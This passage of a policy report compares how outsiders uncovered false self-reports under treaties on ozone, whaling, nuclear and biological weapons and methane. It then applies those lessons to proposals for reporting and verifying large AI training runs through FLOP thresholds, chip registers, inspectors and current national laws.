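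The politics may be harder. Delegates there disagreed about governance, data sharing, liability and the operating arrangements for host countries. In July, Saudi Arabia and India had insisted that stations were voluntary, at the host's full discretion, and not a means of policing or enforcement. Iran's delegate asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to agree to it. The Korean and Japanese stations used to locate China's CFC-11 emissions were valuable partly because China had no say in them, and under such a rule it could have vetoed them.

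### A record that depends on yearly votes in Washington

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a budget for the 2026 fiscal year that would have closed NOAA's research office and ended funding for the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, which analyses the flasks and runs Mauna Loa Observatory. The same budget would have cut NASA's Earth science programme, which supports AGAGE, by about half. Congress did not accept either proposal, and the spending law it passed in January 2026 kept both programmes going.

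The vote protected the measurements for a year. An administration can repeat such a proposal in any budget, and a laboratory can lose experienced staff while Congress is deciding. The damage would be hard to repair, because the CFC-11 finding depended on comparing 2013 with the ten years before it. If NOAA had stopped sampling in 2010 and started again in 2016, its scientists would have seen a slow decline but could not have told when the slowdown began.

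If either the AGAGE or the NOAA network shut down, the other would partly make up for the loss. But with only one network, a government whose reports were in doubt could more easily blame a calibration error. The 2025 budget proposals threatened both networks at once, since both depend heavily on the US government.

### In what sense are these scientists outsiders?

The atmospheric scientists work outside the treaty's reporting system. They calculate emissions without using the parties' figures, so a government cannot change their air measurements by filing a false report. No government reviews their results before they publish, and they do not have to wait for the Implementation Committee.

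They are not outsiders to government. Montzka works for a US agency, and the United States sponsored the first draft decision on CFC-11. Both networks use public money, and their scientists help to write the Scientific Assessment Panel's reports. The HFC-23 gap that the parties discuss each year is the difference between estimates from two of the treaty's own panels, one based on measurements and the other on industrial data and national reports. EIA and the New York Times were outsiders in a stronger sense, because no party to the treaty employed them or commissioned their work.

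This arrangement has served the treaty well. The panels give the scientists a regular audience with governments, which a campaign group has to fight for, and the parties take the panels' reports seriously because they asked for them. Public funding also lets the scientists take the same measurement every week for 40 years, which no newspaper would pay for.

Outside monitoring leaves the choice of what to watch with the governments that pay for it. South Korea and Japan had built their stations for reasons other than monitoring China's foam industry. Nobody chose to build equivalent stations for India, the Middle East or most of Africa. A government there can avoid scrutiny by declining to host a station, without having to falsify a measurement.

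## Have other treaties that rely on self-reports also needed outsiders?

Most of the best-known cases needed outsiders. Soviet biologists kept the records that proved their country had falsified its whaling figures, defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an exile group named two of Iran's secret nuclear sites. North Korea is the clearest exception, because the treaty body's own inspectors caught its false declaration within months. More recently, satellites have detected methane leaks that governments leave out of their figures.

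### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists often describe oversight with two terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), an article about how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself by examining a sample of what agencies do, for example at annual budget hearings. With a "fire alarm", Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the rules and seek a remedy, and steps in when somebody complains. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021) gives an example of a fire alarm from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for treatment at government hospitals.

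McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms. Magazinnik (2020) explains in *The Bureaucracy*, a set of lecture slides, that interest groups then pay for the monitoring, and legislators can concentrate on problems their voters care about and take credit for solving them.

A treaty that relies on outsiders to detect violations needs someone who notices them and a body that has to respond. Under the Montreal Protocol, outside scientists noticed the unreported CFC-11 emissions but could not start a case, and the Secretariat does not look for violations itself.

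### Which treaties get inspectors?

Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, adapted the idea to treaties. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) argues that who does the monitoring depends mainly on whether governments want to protect the people a violation would harm, and on whether those people can easily tell that someone has harmed them and who did it.

| | Victims can easily detect a violation | Victims cannot easily detect it |
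|---|---|---|
| Governments want to protect the victims | Victims notice and their governments complain (trade) | The treaty body monitors (nuclear weapons, International Monetary Fund loans) |
| Governments have little interest in protecting them | Victims notice and campaign groups publicise it (human rights) | Campaign groups do most of the monitoring (many environmental treaties) |

An exporter that faces an illegal trade barrier notices at once, and its government can take the case to the World Trade Organization. Prisoners know that they have been tortured, but the government that should protect them is responsible for the torture. People would not notice any effect from a neighbouring country secretly making plutonium, but governments fear it enough to pay for inspectors.

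Nobody can feel the ozone layer thinning or trace the damage to a factory. Governments want to protect their citizens from other countries' pollution, but they also want to spare their industries the cost of stricter rules. Dai therefore expects governments to give environmental treaty bodies little money or authority and to leave campaign groups to detect most violations.

The CFC-11 case only partly fits Dai's scheme. EIA's campaigners found foam makers who used the gas, but scientists doing government-funded research on the atmosphere had already found the emissions. The scheme has no obvious place for scientists who come across a violation this way.

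Dai also warns against simply copying nuclear inspections into environmental treaties, because governments would have to want inspections enough to pay for them and submit to them. The disputes in Kigali over monitoring stations support that warning. But Dai's theory is about who does the monitoring, and Dai does not claim that the resulting monitoring finds every violation.

### Soviet whaling: 45 years

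Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. Its members, meeting as the International Whaling Commission (IWC), set catch limits and banned the hunting of some species. Whaling countries had to tell a statistics bureau the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. The inspectors who sailed with the Soviet fleets worked for the Soviet government.

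The Soviet Union began falsifying its whaling reports in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third.

| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
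| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The fleets reported about one in 18 of the humpbacks they killed, but they reported almost 8,000 more fin whales than they killed. Fin whales were legal to hunt, and Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell say in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* that inflating the catch of legal species made the totals look credible. In a later paper, Ivashchenko and Clapham are less sure of the reason. According to *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Soviet figures for that ocean were false for 8 of the 12 species hunted.

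The false reports also led the IWC to adopt a harmful rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take more females, which were already the more depleted sex.

Soviet planners gave each whaling fleet a production target, and crews earned a 25 per cent bonus for meeting it and 60 per cent for beating it by a fifth. The planners often set the next year's target at the level the fleet had just reached. In a 1966 report, inspectors on one fleet recorded that 4,391 of its 6,006 whales, or 73 per cent, had been caught in breach of the rules. Soviet ministries had the true whaling figures, whereas nobody has shown that national officials in Beijing knew about the illegal CFC-11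 production.

Other governments had reasons to be suspicious. The Soviet Union had agreed to take a fifth of the Antarctic catch limit, a share that two fleets could easily have caught, but by the early 1960s it was sending four. The IWC held no official discussion of this. Humpbacks became so scarce that shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand closed. But every whaling country had been hunting too much, so the decline could not be traced to one of them. Dai describes the same difficulty with overfishing, where everyone can see the stock shrinking without knowing who is to blame. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the IWC knew the Soviet Union was whaling illegally but probably did not know how much.

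Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling factory ships in 1954. Soviet delegates delayed the plan, first because some whaling countries had left the convention and later because they wanted new national quotas. They also asked that only observers from communist countries board Soviet ships. Scientists on a Soviet fleet had already estimated, in a secret report on the 1961–62 season, that 60 per cent of the Soviet Antarctic catch broke the rules and that this whaling would have to stop if observers came.

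The scheme began in 1972, and large-scale illegal whaling stopped. Some falsification continued, partly because observers could be careless. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes a Japanese observer who drank vodka and missed, or ignored, an illegally caught blue whale. Earlier evidence also suggests that outsiders on board made a difference. Norwegians sailed on the first Soviet Antarctic fleet for its first two seasons, and the fleet began catching whales illegally only in the third.

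Campaigners watched the fleets too. Greenpeace confronted Soviet whalers at sea and publicised an image of them firing a harpoon over its inflatable boat. The image influenced public opinion, but it did not show how many whales the fleets had left out of their reports.

The figures came out in November 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, described the campaign at a conference on marine mammals. The industry had kept accurate records for its own planning and research, and some Soviet biologists had preserved them. One biologist, Dmitriy Tormosov, kept more than 57,000 records of individual whales.

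The corrected Soviet figures then provided evidence against Japan. Clapham and Ivashchenko's *Stretching the truth* compared the true lengths of sperm whales that a Soviet fleet had caught in the southern hemisphere with the lengths Japan had reported for the same years, and concluded that Japan had falsified its statistics.

### Nuclear safeguards: inspectors who mostly checked what governments declared

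The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The others declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the declarations with factory records, confirm the location, identity and quantity of the material, and investigate any that is missing. If they suspect a violation, the agency can request a special inspection. These inspections are the closest thing to a police patrol in any of these cases, but their results have been mixed.

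Throughout the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites about every six months and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq spent about nine years working on enriching uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings at a complex the inspectors regularly visited. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. With help from a defector and foreign intelligence, they found enrichment equipment that Iraqi soldiers were trying to move on lorries.

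In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant with cloths, and laboratories analysed the dust.

The dust could show when the plutonium had been separated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, after two years 10, and after three years 16. Dust from a single separation should all have been the same age. The samples had several ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and had probably made more than it declared.

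The IAEA then asked to visit two undeclared sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from the extra operations. The agency had seen American satellite photographs of the sites. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The following month the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

North Korea had given inspectors a false figure they could test and had let them into the building where the evidence was. Even so, the agency needed an outsider's photographs to know where else to look, and it never established how much plutonium North Korea had.

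Iran's case began outside the agency, when an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in August 2002 that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service had given the group the information. The announcement did not by itself prove a breach, because the rules that applied to Iran let it wait to declare a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. But when inspectors followed up in 2003, they found that Iran had enriched small amounts of uranium without reporting it and had hidden its enrichment programme for 18 years.

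Dai's theory correctly predicts that governments would pay for nuclear inspectors. But in Iraq and Iran, the inspectors found the undeclared work only after a war or an informant led them to it. In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. Governments can choose not to join it, much as they can decline to host an atmospheric station.

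### Soviet biological weapons: a treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans developing and producing germ weapons. The victims would be people in other countries, who could not easily detect a secret programme. By Dai's reasoning, governments should have created a strong inspection body, but they created none. Negotiators in the early 1970s expected germ weapons to be of little military use and inspections to be difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

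The Soviet government helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, largely behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Members did not have to file regular declarations. From 1987 they exchanged information about their laboratories, but only as a political commitment, and the Soviet submissions did not mention the weapons.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The next year the US government accused the Soviet Union of a possible violation, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outsiders could examine the site.

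Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, reached the United States in 1992. The British and American governments pressed Moscow in private, and Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the treaty came into force.

Outside scientists could not investigate Sverdlovsk properly until then. A team led by Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military plant, in line with the wind on one particular day. Scientists later used a similar method to trace CFC-11 to eastern China, but they had air samples from two other countries, whereas the anthrax evidence was in Soviet hospitals and cemeteries, and Soviet officials had confiscated many of the medical records.

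### Methane: an alarm that few governments answer

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. Governments report their methane emissions under the UN climate convention, usually estimating them by multiplying the number of wells, kilometres of pipeline or cattle by a standard rate for each. A valve stuck open does not change the number of wells, so this method can miss the methane that leaks from it.

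Satellites can see large leaks because methane absorbs particular infrared wavelengths in sunlight reflected from the ground. Scientists measure how much extra methane a plume contains and use the wind speed to calculate how quickly the source must be replacing it:

leak rate = extra methane in the plume × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

If a plume two kilometres long contains one tonne of extra methane and the wind blows at ten kilometres an hour, the wind clears the plume five times an hour, so the source is releasing about five tonnes an hour.

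In 2025 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimated that the energy industry's methane emissions were about 80 per cent higher than governments reported. The agency bases its estimates on satellite readings, other measurements and its own calculations. Many governments use outdated standard rates to estimate emissions, so the gap doesn't prove that they are lying. It isn't a treaty violation either, because the climate agreements don't set binding methane limits for individual countries.

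UNEP's methane observatory uses satellite images to alert governments and companies to large leaks. It reported in 2025 that it had sent more than 3,500 alerts and that the response rate had risen from 1 per cent to 12 per cent in a year. The alerts work much like a fire alarm, but nobody is obliged to respond. Satellites can also fail. MethaneSAT, which the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, launched in March 2024, stopped responding in June 2025.

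### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the government declared | What had happened | Who found out | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Almost no production worldwide | Illegal production, much of it probably in China | Government-funded scientists, then campaigners and journalists | About 5 years |
| Soviet whaling | About 355,000 whales | About 534,000 whales | Soviet biologists and a presidential adviser | 45 years |
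| Iraq | Reactor fuel, all accounted for | Secret work on enriching uranium | Inspectors with wartime powers, a defector and intelligence agencies | About 9 years |
| North Korea | One plutonium separation | Several | IAEA inspectors, then American satellites | Up to 3 years, but months after the declaration |
| Iran | No enrichment | A hidden enrichment programme | An exile group, then IAEA inspectors | About 17 years |
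| Soviet biological weapons | No weapons work | A large weapons programme | Defectors | 14 years to the first defector |
| Methane | National inventories | Higher emissions in many countries | Satellite operators and researchers | Continuing |

The faster discoveries had several things in common. The first was physical evidence that the government could not keep from investigators. CFC-11 and methane drift across borders. North Korea's plutonium dust stayed in one building, but the government had agreed to let inspectors in. In the slower cases, whales killed in the open ocean left almost no evidence, and the evidence at Sverdlovsk stayed under Soviet control.

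Investigators also needed a baseline, meaning a figure or pattern to compare the evidence with. Atmospheric scientists knew roughly how fast CFC-11 should be declining, and IAEA inspectors had North Korea's claim of a single separation. Estimates of whale numbers were too uncertain to show that one country had killed 46,000 more humpbacks than it reported. The Biological Weapons Convention did not require any figure.

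Someone also has to be paid to look for violations, preferably by an organisation other than the one under suspicion. NOAA's chemists and the IAEA's inspectors had independent employers, but Soviet whaling inspectors worked for the government that set the production targets. Even independent inspectors can miss violations they have no reason to look for, as in Iraq, where IAEA inspectors spent a decade checking buildings other than those where the secret weapons work was done.

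Finally, for detection to have any effect, a body must be able to act on the finding. China's national government had the power to close the illegal plants and did so. A government that suspected Soviet biological weapons could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Most methane alerts go unanswered. The North Korean case met all the other conditions, and the IAEA's board acted quickly, but the country went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

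Whaling and the biological weapons programme met almost none of these conditions, but both still came to light, through people rather than physical evidence. A large programme needs many staff, any of whom may defect or keep records. But governments can make that dangerous, and nobody can predict when it will happen. Insiders exposed the Soviet programmes only as the state was opening up or after it had collapsed.

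These conditions come from a few cases that somebody eventually exposed, so they cannot show how many violations remain hidden. In *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) coded the design of nearly 200 agreements instead of starting from famous scandals, but the text of a treaty cannot show how many breaches went unnoticed. Dai notes that South Africa kept its nuclear weapons work out of public view for about 20 years. Its bombs did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it built them before joining. The world learned of them when the president announced in 1993 that the country had dismantled them.

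The list also leaves out violations that never happened because governments expected inspectors to catch them. Inspectors may therefore look less useful than they are, since their failures become well known and the cheating they prevent goes unrecorded. The Soviet Antarctic fleet's two lawful seasons are known only because biologists later released their records. If the biologists had destroyed those records, historians might still be using the official Soviet figures.

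## What would an international AI body ask governments to report?

Most proposals would have governments, or companies answering to them, report large training runs and the chips and data centres used for them. Some would also collect the results of safety tests. No agreement in force appears to oblige a state to report training runs to an international body. Existing reporting duties fall mainly on companies, which report to the European Commission or American state governments.

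### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer repeatedly processes data, measures how far the model's output is from what its developers want, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly, so that it includes later adjustments to a finished model. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

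FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. It measures the total amount of computation, much as tonnes measure the production of CFC-11. A company can estimate it from its hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds of running

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second during training. The table uses that rate to show how long it would take to reach four thresholds.

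| FLOP | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Governments must report the run (draft treaty) | 1 week | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Governments must ban the run (draft treaty) | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | The company must notify the European Commission | 20 years | 4 months |
| 10²⁶ | California's and New York's safety laws can apply | 200 years | 3 years |

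Lawmakers use FLOP because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. But FLOP is an imperfect guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes about 9 × 10²⁴ today. An AI body would have to keep lowering its thresholds and collecting reports from more developers. The ozone treaty's parties did not have this problem, because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whenever it is emitted.

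### What the reports would contain

Under the draft treaty, a government would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The report would include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, report only after the factories have made the gas.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that companies send similar information to their national regulator instead. Companies would describe the training method, data and hardware before building a model. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP as a possible threshold.

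Chips and data centres are easier to count than training runs because they are physical objects. Scher and colleagues propose that each government register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Governments would file the first register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the AI body had certified their destruction. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 chips and requiring the operators to account for every chip they buy and to report customers who train advanced models.

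A chip register would allow a check that the Ozone Secretariat cannot do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls it compute accounting, in which inspectors try to match all of a data centre's large-scale computing to permitted activities. Suppose a declared site has 10,000 H100s, which could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the operator declares 2 × 10²⁵ for running existing models and 0.2 × 10²⁵ for permitted training, then 0.4 × 10²⁵ is unaccounted for, which is four times the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. The chips may have been idle, but an inspector would have a reason to ask. The check would still miss any data centre that nobody had declared, just as reporting missed the hidden CFC-11 plant.

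Safety tests play a smaller part in the proposals. Trager and colleagues propose that the company or an outside evaluator assess a model's risks for the national regulator. Under the draft treaty, the AI body could ask for copies of a model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked dangerous.

Neither proposal has a detailed system for reporting accidents. Scher and colleagues would require a government that discovers an illegal training run to stop and report it. In their 2019 decision on CFC-11, the ozone treaty's parties asked only for an explanation.

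### Who would check the reports

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license and inspect the companies. The organisation's staff would audit whether a country's rules met common standards and whether its regulator could enforce them.

Certifying countries' oversight of AI would copy civil aviation, in which a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits national regulators. The United States can bar a country's airlines if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards. For AI, certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell them chips. A company that filed a false report would face its own regulator, while a country that tolerated false reports could lose its certificate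 and its export markets. Countries could make enforcing these trade limits a condition of certification, so that governments would not have to decide each time whether to punish another country.

Trager and colleagues chose this design partly to protect secrets. International inspectors examining the leading companies might learn how to build their models, and a national regulator can act as a "firewall" between them. The inspectors would then not see the companies' figures, though they are best placed to doubt them. An audit of China's regulators before 2018 might have revealed that provincial inspectors lacked the equipment to detect CFC-11, but it would probably not have found an illegal workshop. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of a lift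 company and doubted that people would trust a lift that only the building's owner had inspected.

Others want an agency more like the IAEA, with its own inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments begin by sharing information and start trial inspections of data centres only in the fifth phase. Inspectors might check a random sample of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. The paper's history of the IAEA suggests that this could be slow, because governments agreed on the agency's model inspection agreement about 13 years after founding it.

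*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish a government itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects an AI version of the agency to have the same limit and to depend on states' consent. Trager and colleagues object that referrals to the Security Council are slow and highly political. The United States and China, which lead in AI, could also veto any Council measure against themselves.

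Supporters sometimes overstate what nuclear inspectors have achieved. An exile group named Iran's Natanz enrichment site before IAEA inspectors investigated it, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency's monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities.

Scher and colleagues' proposal relies least on trust. They argue that voluntary declarations of chips would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and give written approval for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Declared data centres would be monitored continuously, possibly with cameras and measurements of power use. The AI body's staff could also rerun a declared computation to check whether it gave the declared result.

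A government that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally other measures to disrupt the project. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not defend a hidden run by saying it was harmless.

Under the draft treaty, a council initially made up of the United States and China would approve special inspections at short notice, and it could act only if both voted in favor. On that wording, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

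| | Trager and colleagues | Agency modelled on the IAEA | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies to their national regulator | Governments to the agency | Governments to the AI body |
| Who checks | The regulator, whose work the international body audits | The agency's inspectors, where governments admit them | American and Chinese inspectors, with the AI body's staff |
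| What follows a false report | National penalties for the company, and possible loss of certification and trade for the country | Possible referral to the Security Council | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The Montreal Protocol has had little visible influence on these designs. Scher and colleagues mention it as a treaty that led a government to restrict its own industry, because after the United States ratified it, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances. The bibliography of Trager and colleagues includes a 1991 article by Elizabeth Barratt-Brown on how the parties could monitor compliance with the Protocol, but the models they name are the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, draws on the nuclear and chemical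 weapons treaties.

### What companies have to report today

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to report training runs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to be among the most advanced, and so classes it as having "systemic risk". The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It can argue in the same notification that its model should not be classed this way.

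Under the Act, if the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that a company hasn't reported, it can classify the model itself, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines. Companies with such models must also report serious incidents, according to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*. But the Act covers companies that put models on the EU market, so the Commission may never hear of a model that a company develops and uses only elsewhere.

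California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the largest must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers do not have to announce each training run. The law is a partial "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because it protects employees who report dangers and lets members of the public report incidents to the office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

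New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors can test a company's claims against its internal records, which an official reading a form cannot do, although much will depend on which records the auditors can see.

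Two existing arrangements, one international and one national, are voluntary. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts the reporting framework for it. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord at the White House (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

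The US–China incident channel is the only one of these arrangements in which governments would report to each other. The White House announced it after the presidents' summit in September 2026, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would count, or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

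Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California already requires such reports, but they go first to a state office, not to the federal officials who would talk to Beijing.

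| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies to the European Commission | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
| California's SB 53 | Companies to the state's emergency office | The attorney general can sue, and employees and the public can report problems |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Companies to an office in the financial regulator | That office, and the attorney general can sue |
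| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Companies to auditors | The auditors |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies to the OECD, which publishes the answers | Nobody has a formal duty to |
| White House accord | Companies to outside auditors | The auditors, without legal force behind them |
| US–China incident channel | Each government to the other | No agreed method |

Even the US–China channel concerns incidents, not training runs. The European Commission, which is an international institution in a broad sense, receives figures for training runs, but from companies rather than from the EU's member states.

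### How a figure could go wrong on its way to an AI body

Suppose an AI body required governments to report every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory trains a model on 3,000 H100s for 31 days, using about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then uses another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve the model's reasoning through trial and error. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the government should report the model. The figure could become inaccurate or be lost at six points.

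1. **The engineers' estimate.** Engineers may not know exactly how hard the chips worked. If they assume half of top speed and the chips actually averaged 60 per cent, the true total is a fifth higher than their estimate.
2. **What the company counts.** If the company counts only the first stage, it arrives at 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, and every number in its records is accurate. Rules can close some of these gaps. For smaller models that a company derives from a large one, the EU's guidelines can require it to include the computation behind the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).
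3. **Whether the company files.** A company that wants to hide the run can simply not report it. It could also rent chips in another country, and each government might assume that the other would file. If data centres reported their customers as well, regulators could compare the two records, as the Ozone Secretariat's staff can compare one country's exports with another's imports.
4. **The national regulator's check.** An official who redoes the company's multiplication will get the same answer. Finding the missing stage would take access to the computer logs and someone who understands them. The regulator may also be reluctant to embarrass a company that its government regards as a national asset.
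5. **What the government passes on.** The government could leave out military training runs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often regulate those areas through unpublished rules. In the system that Trager and colleagues propose, the figure might go no further than the national regulator.
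6. **The AI body's own check.** If the government reports 8 × 10²⁴ or nothing at all, the body's staff have no reason to ask questions. If they also have a chip register and inspectors, they can ask what 3,000 chips were doing that month. Without them, they are in the same position as the officials in Nairobi.

The body might also have to keep the reported figures secret, because companies and governments consider training details commercially or militarily sensitive. Atmospheric scientists could show that something was wrong with the CFC-11 reports partly because they could see how much production governments had declared. Scher and colleagues propose that the AI body share its information about declared training runs with the United States and China, to help them verify compliance independently. Researchers without access to those declarations might detect a large training run but be unable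 to tell whether a government had reported it.

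## Could outsiders detect an unreported AI training run?

Outsiders could probably notice a very large undeclared data centre, but they could not tell whether anyone was training a model inside it. Research groups already use company accounts, customs records and satellite images to estimate how many AI chips exist and where many of them are. The errors in those estimates are far larger than the number of chips a reportable training run would need. Researchers have proposed ways to check what chips are computing, but most of these methods require the consent of whoever runs the chips.

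### What takes the place of the atmosphere?

Outsiders looking for an unreported AI training run have no complete substitute for the air measurements that revealed the CFC-11 emissions. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, but the heat from chips training a model disperses quickly and is no different from the heat of any other computing.

The best substitute for air measurements is tracking the supply of chips. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the specialised chips behind advanced AI, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Chips last for years, and nobody can train a large model without thousands of them. If outsiders knew how many chips existed and counted those in known data centres, a hidden data centre would show up as a shortfall.

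A shortfall in the chip count would still be weaker evidence of a violation than CFC-11 in the air. The illegal production itself released the gas, whereas a missing chip may not have been used to break any rules. Chips in declared data centres can also be used to break the rules.

### How many chips would a run need?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's safety law can apply, and takes 90 days over it.

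| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Top speed of one Nvidia H100 chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40 per cent |
| Length of 90 days | 7.8 million seconds |
| Work done by one chip | 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Chips needed | About 32,000 |
| Power per chip, including servers and cooling | 1.4 kilowatts |
| Total power | About 45 megawatts |

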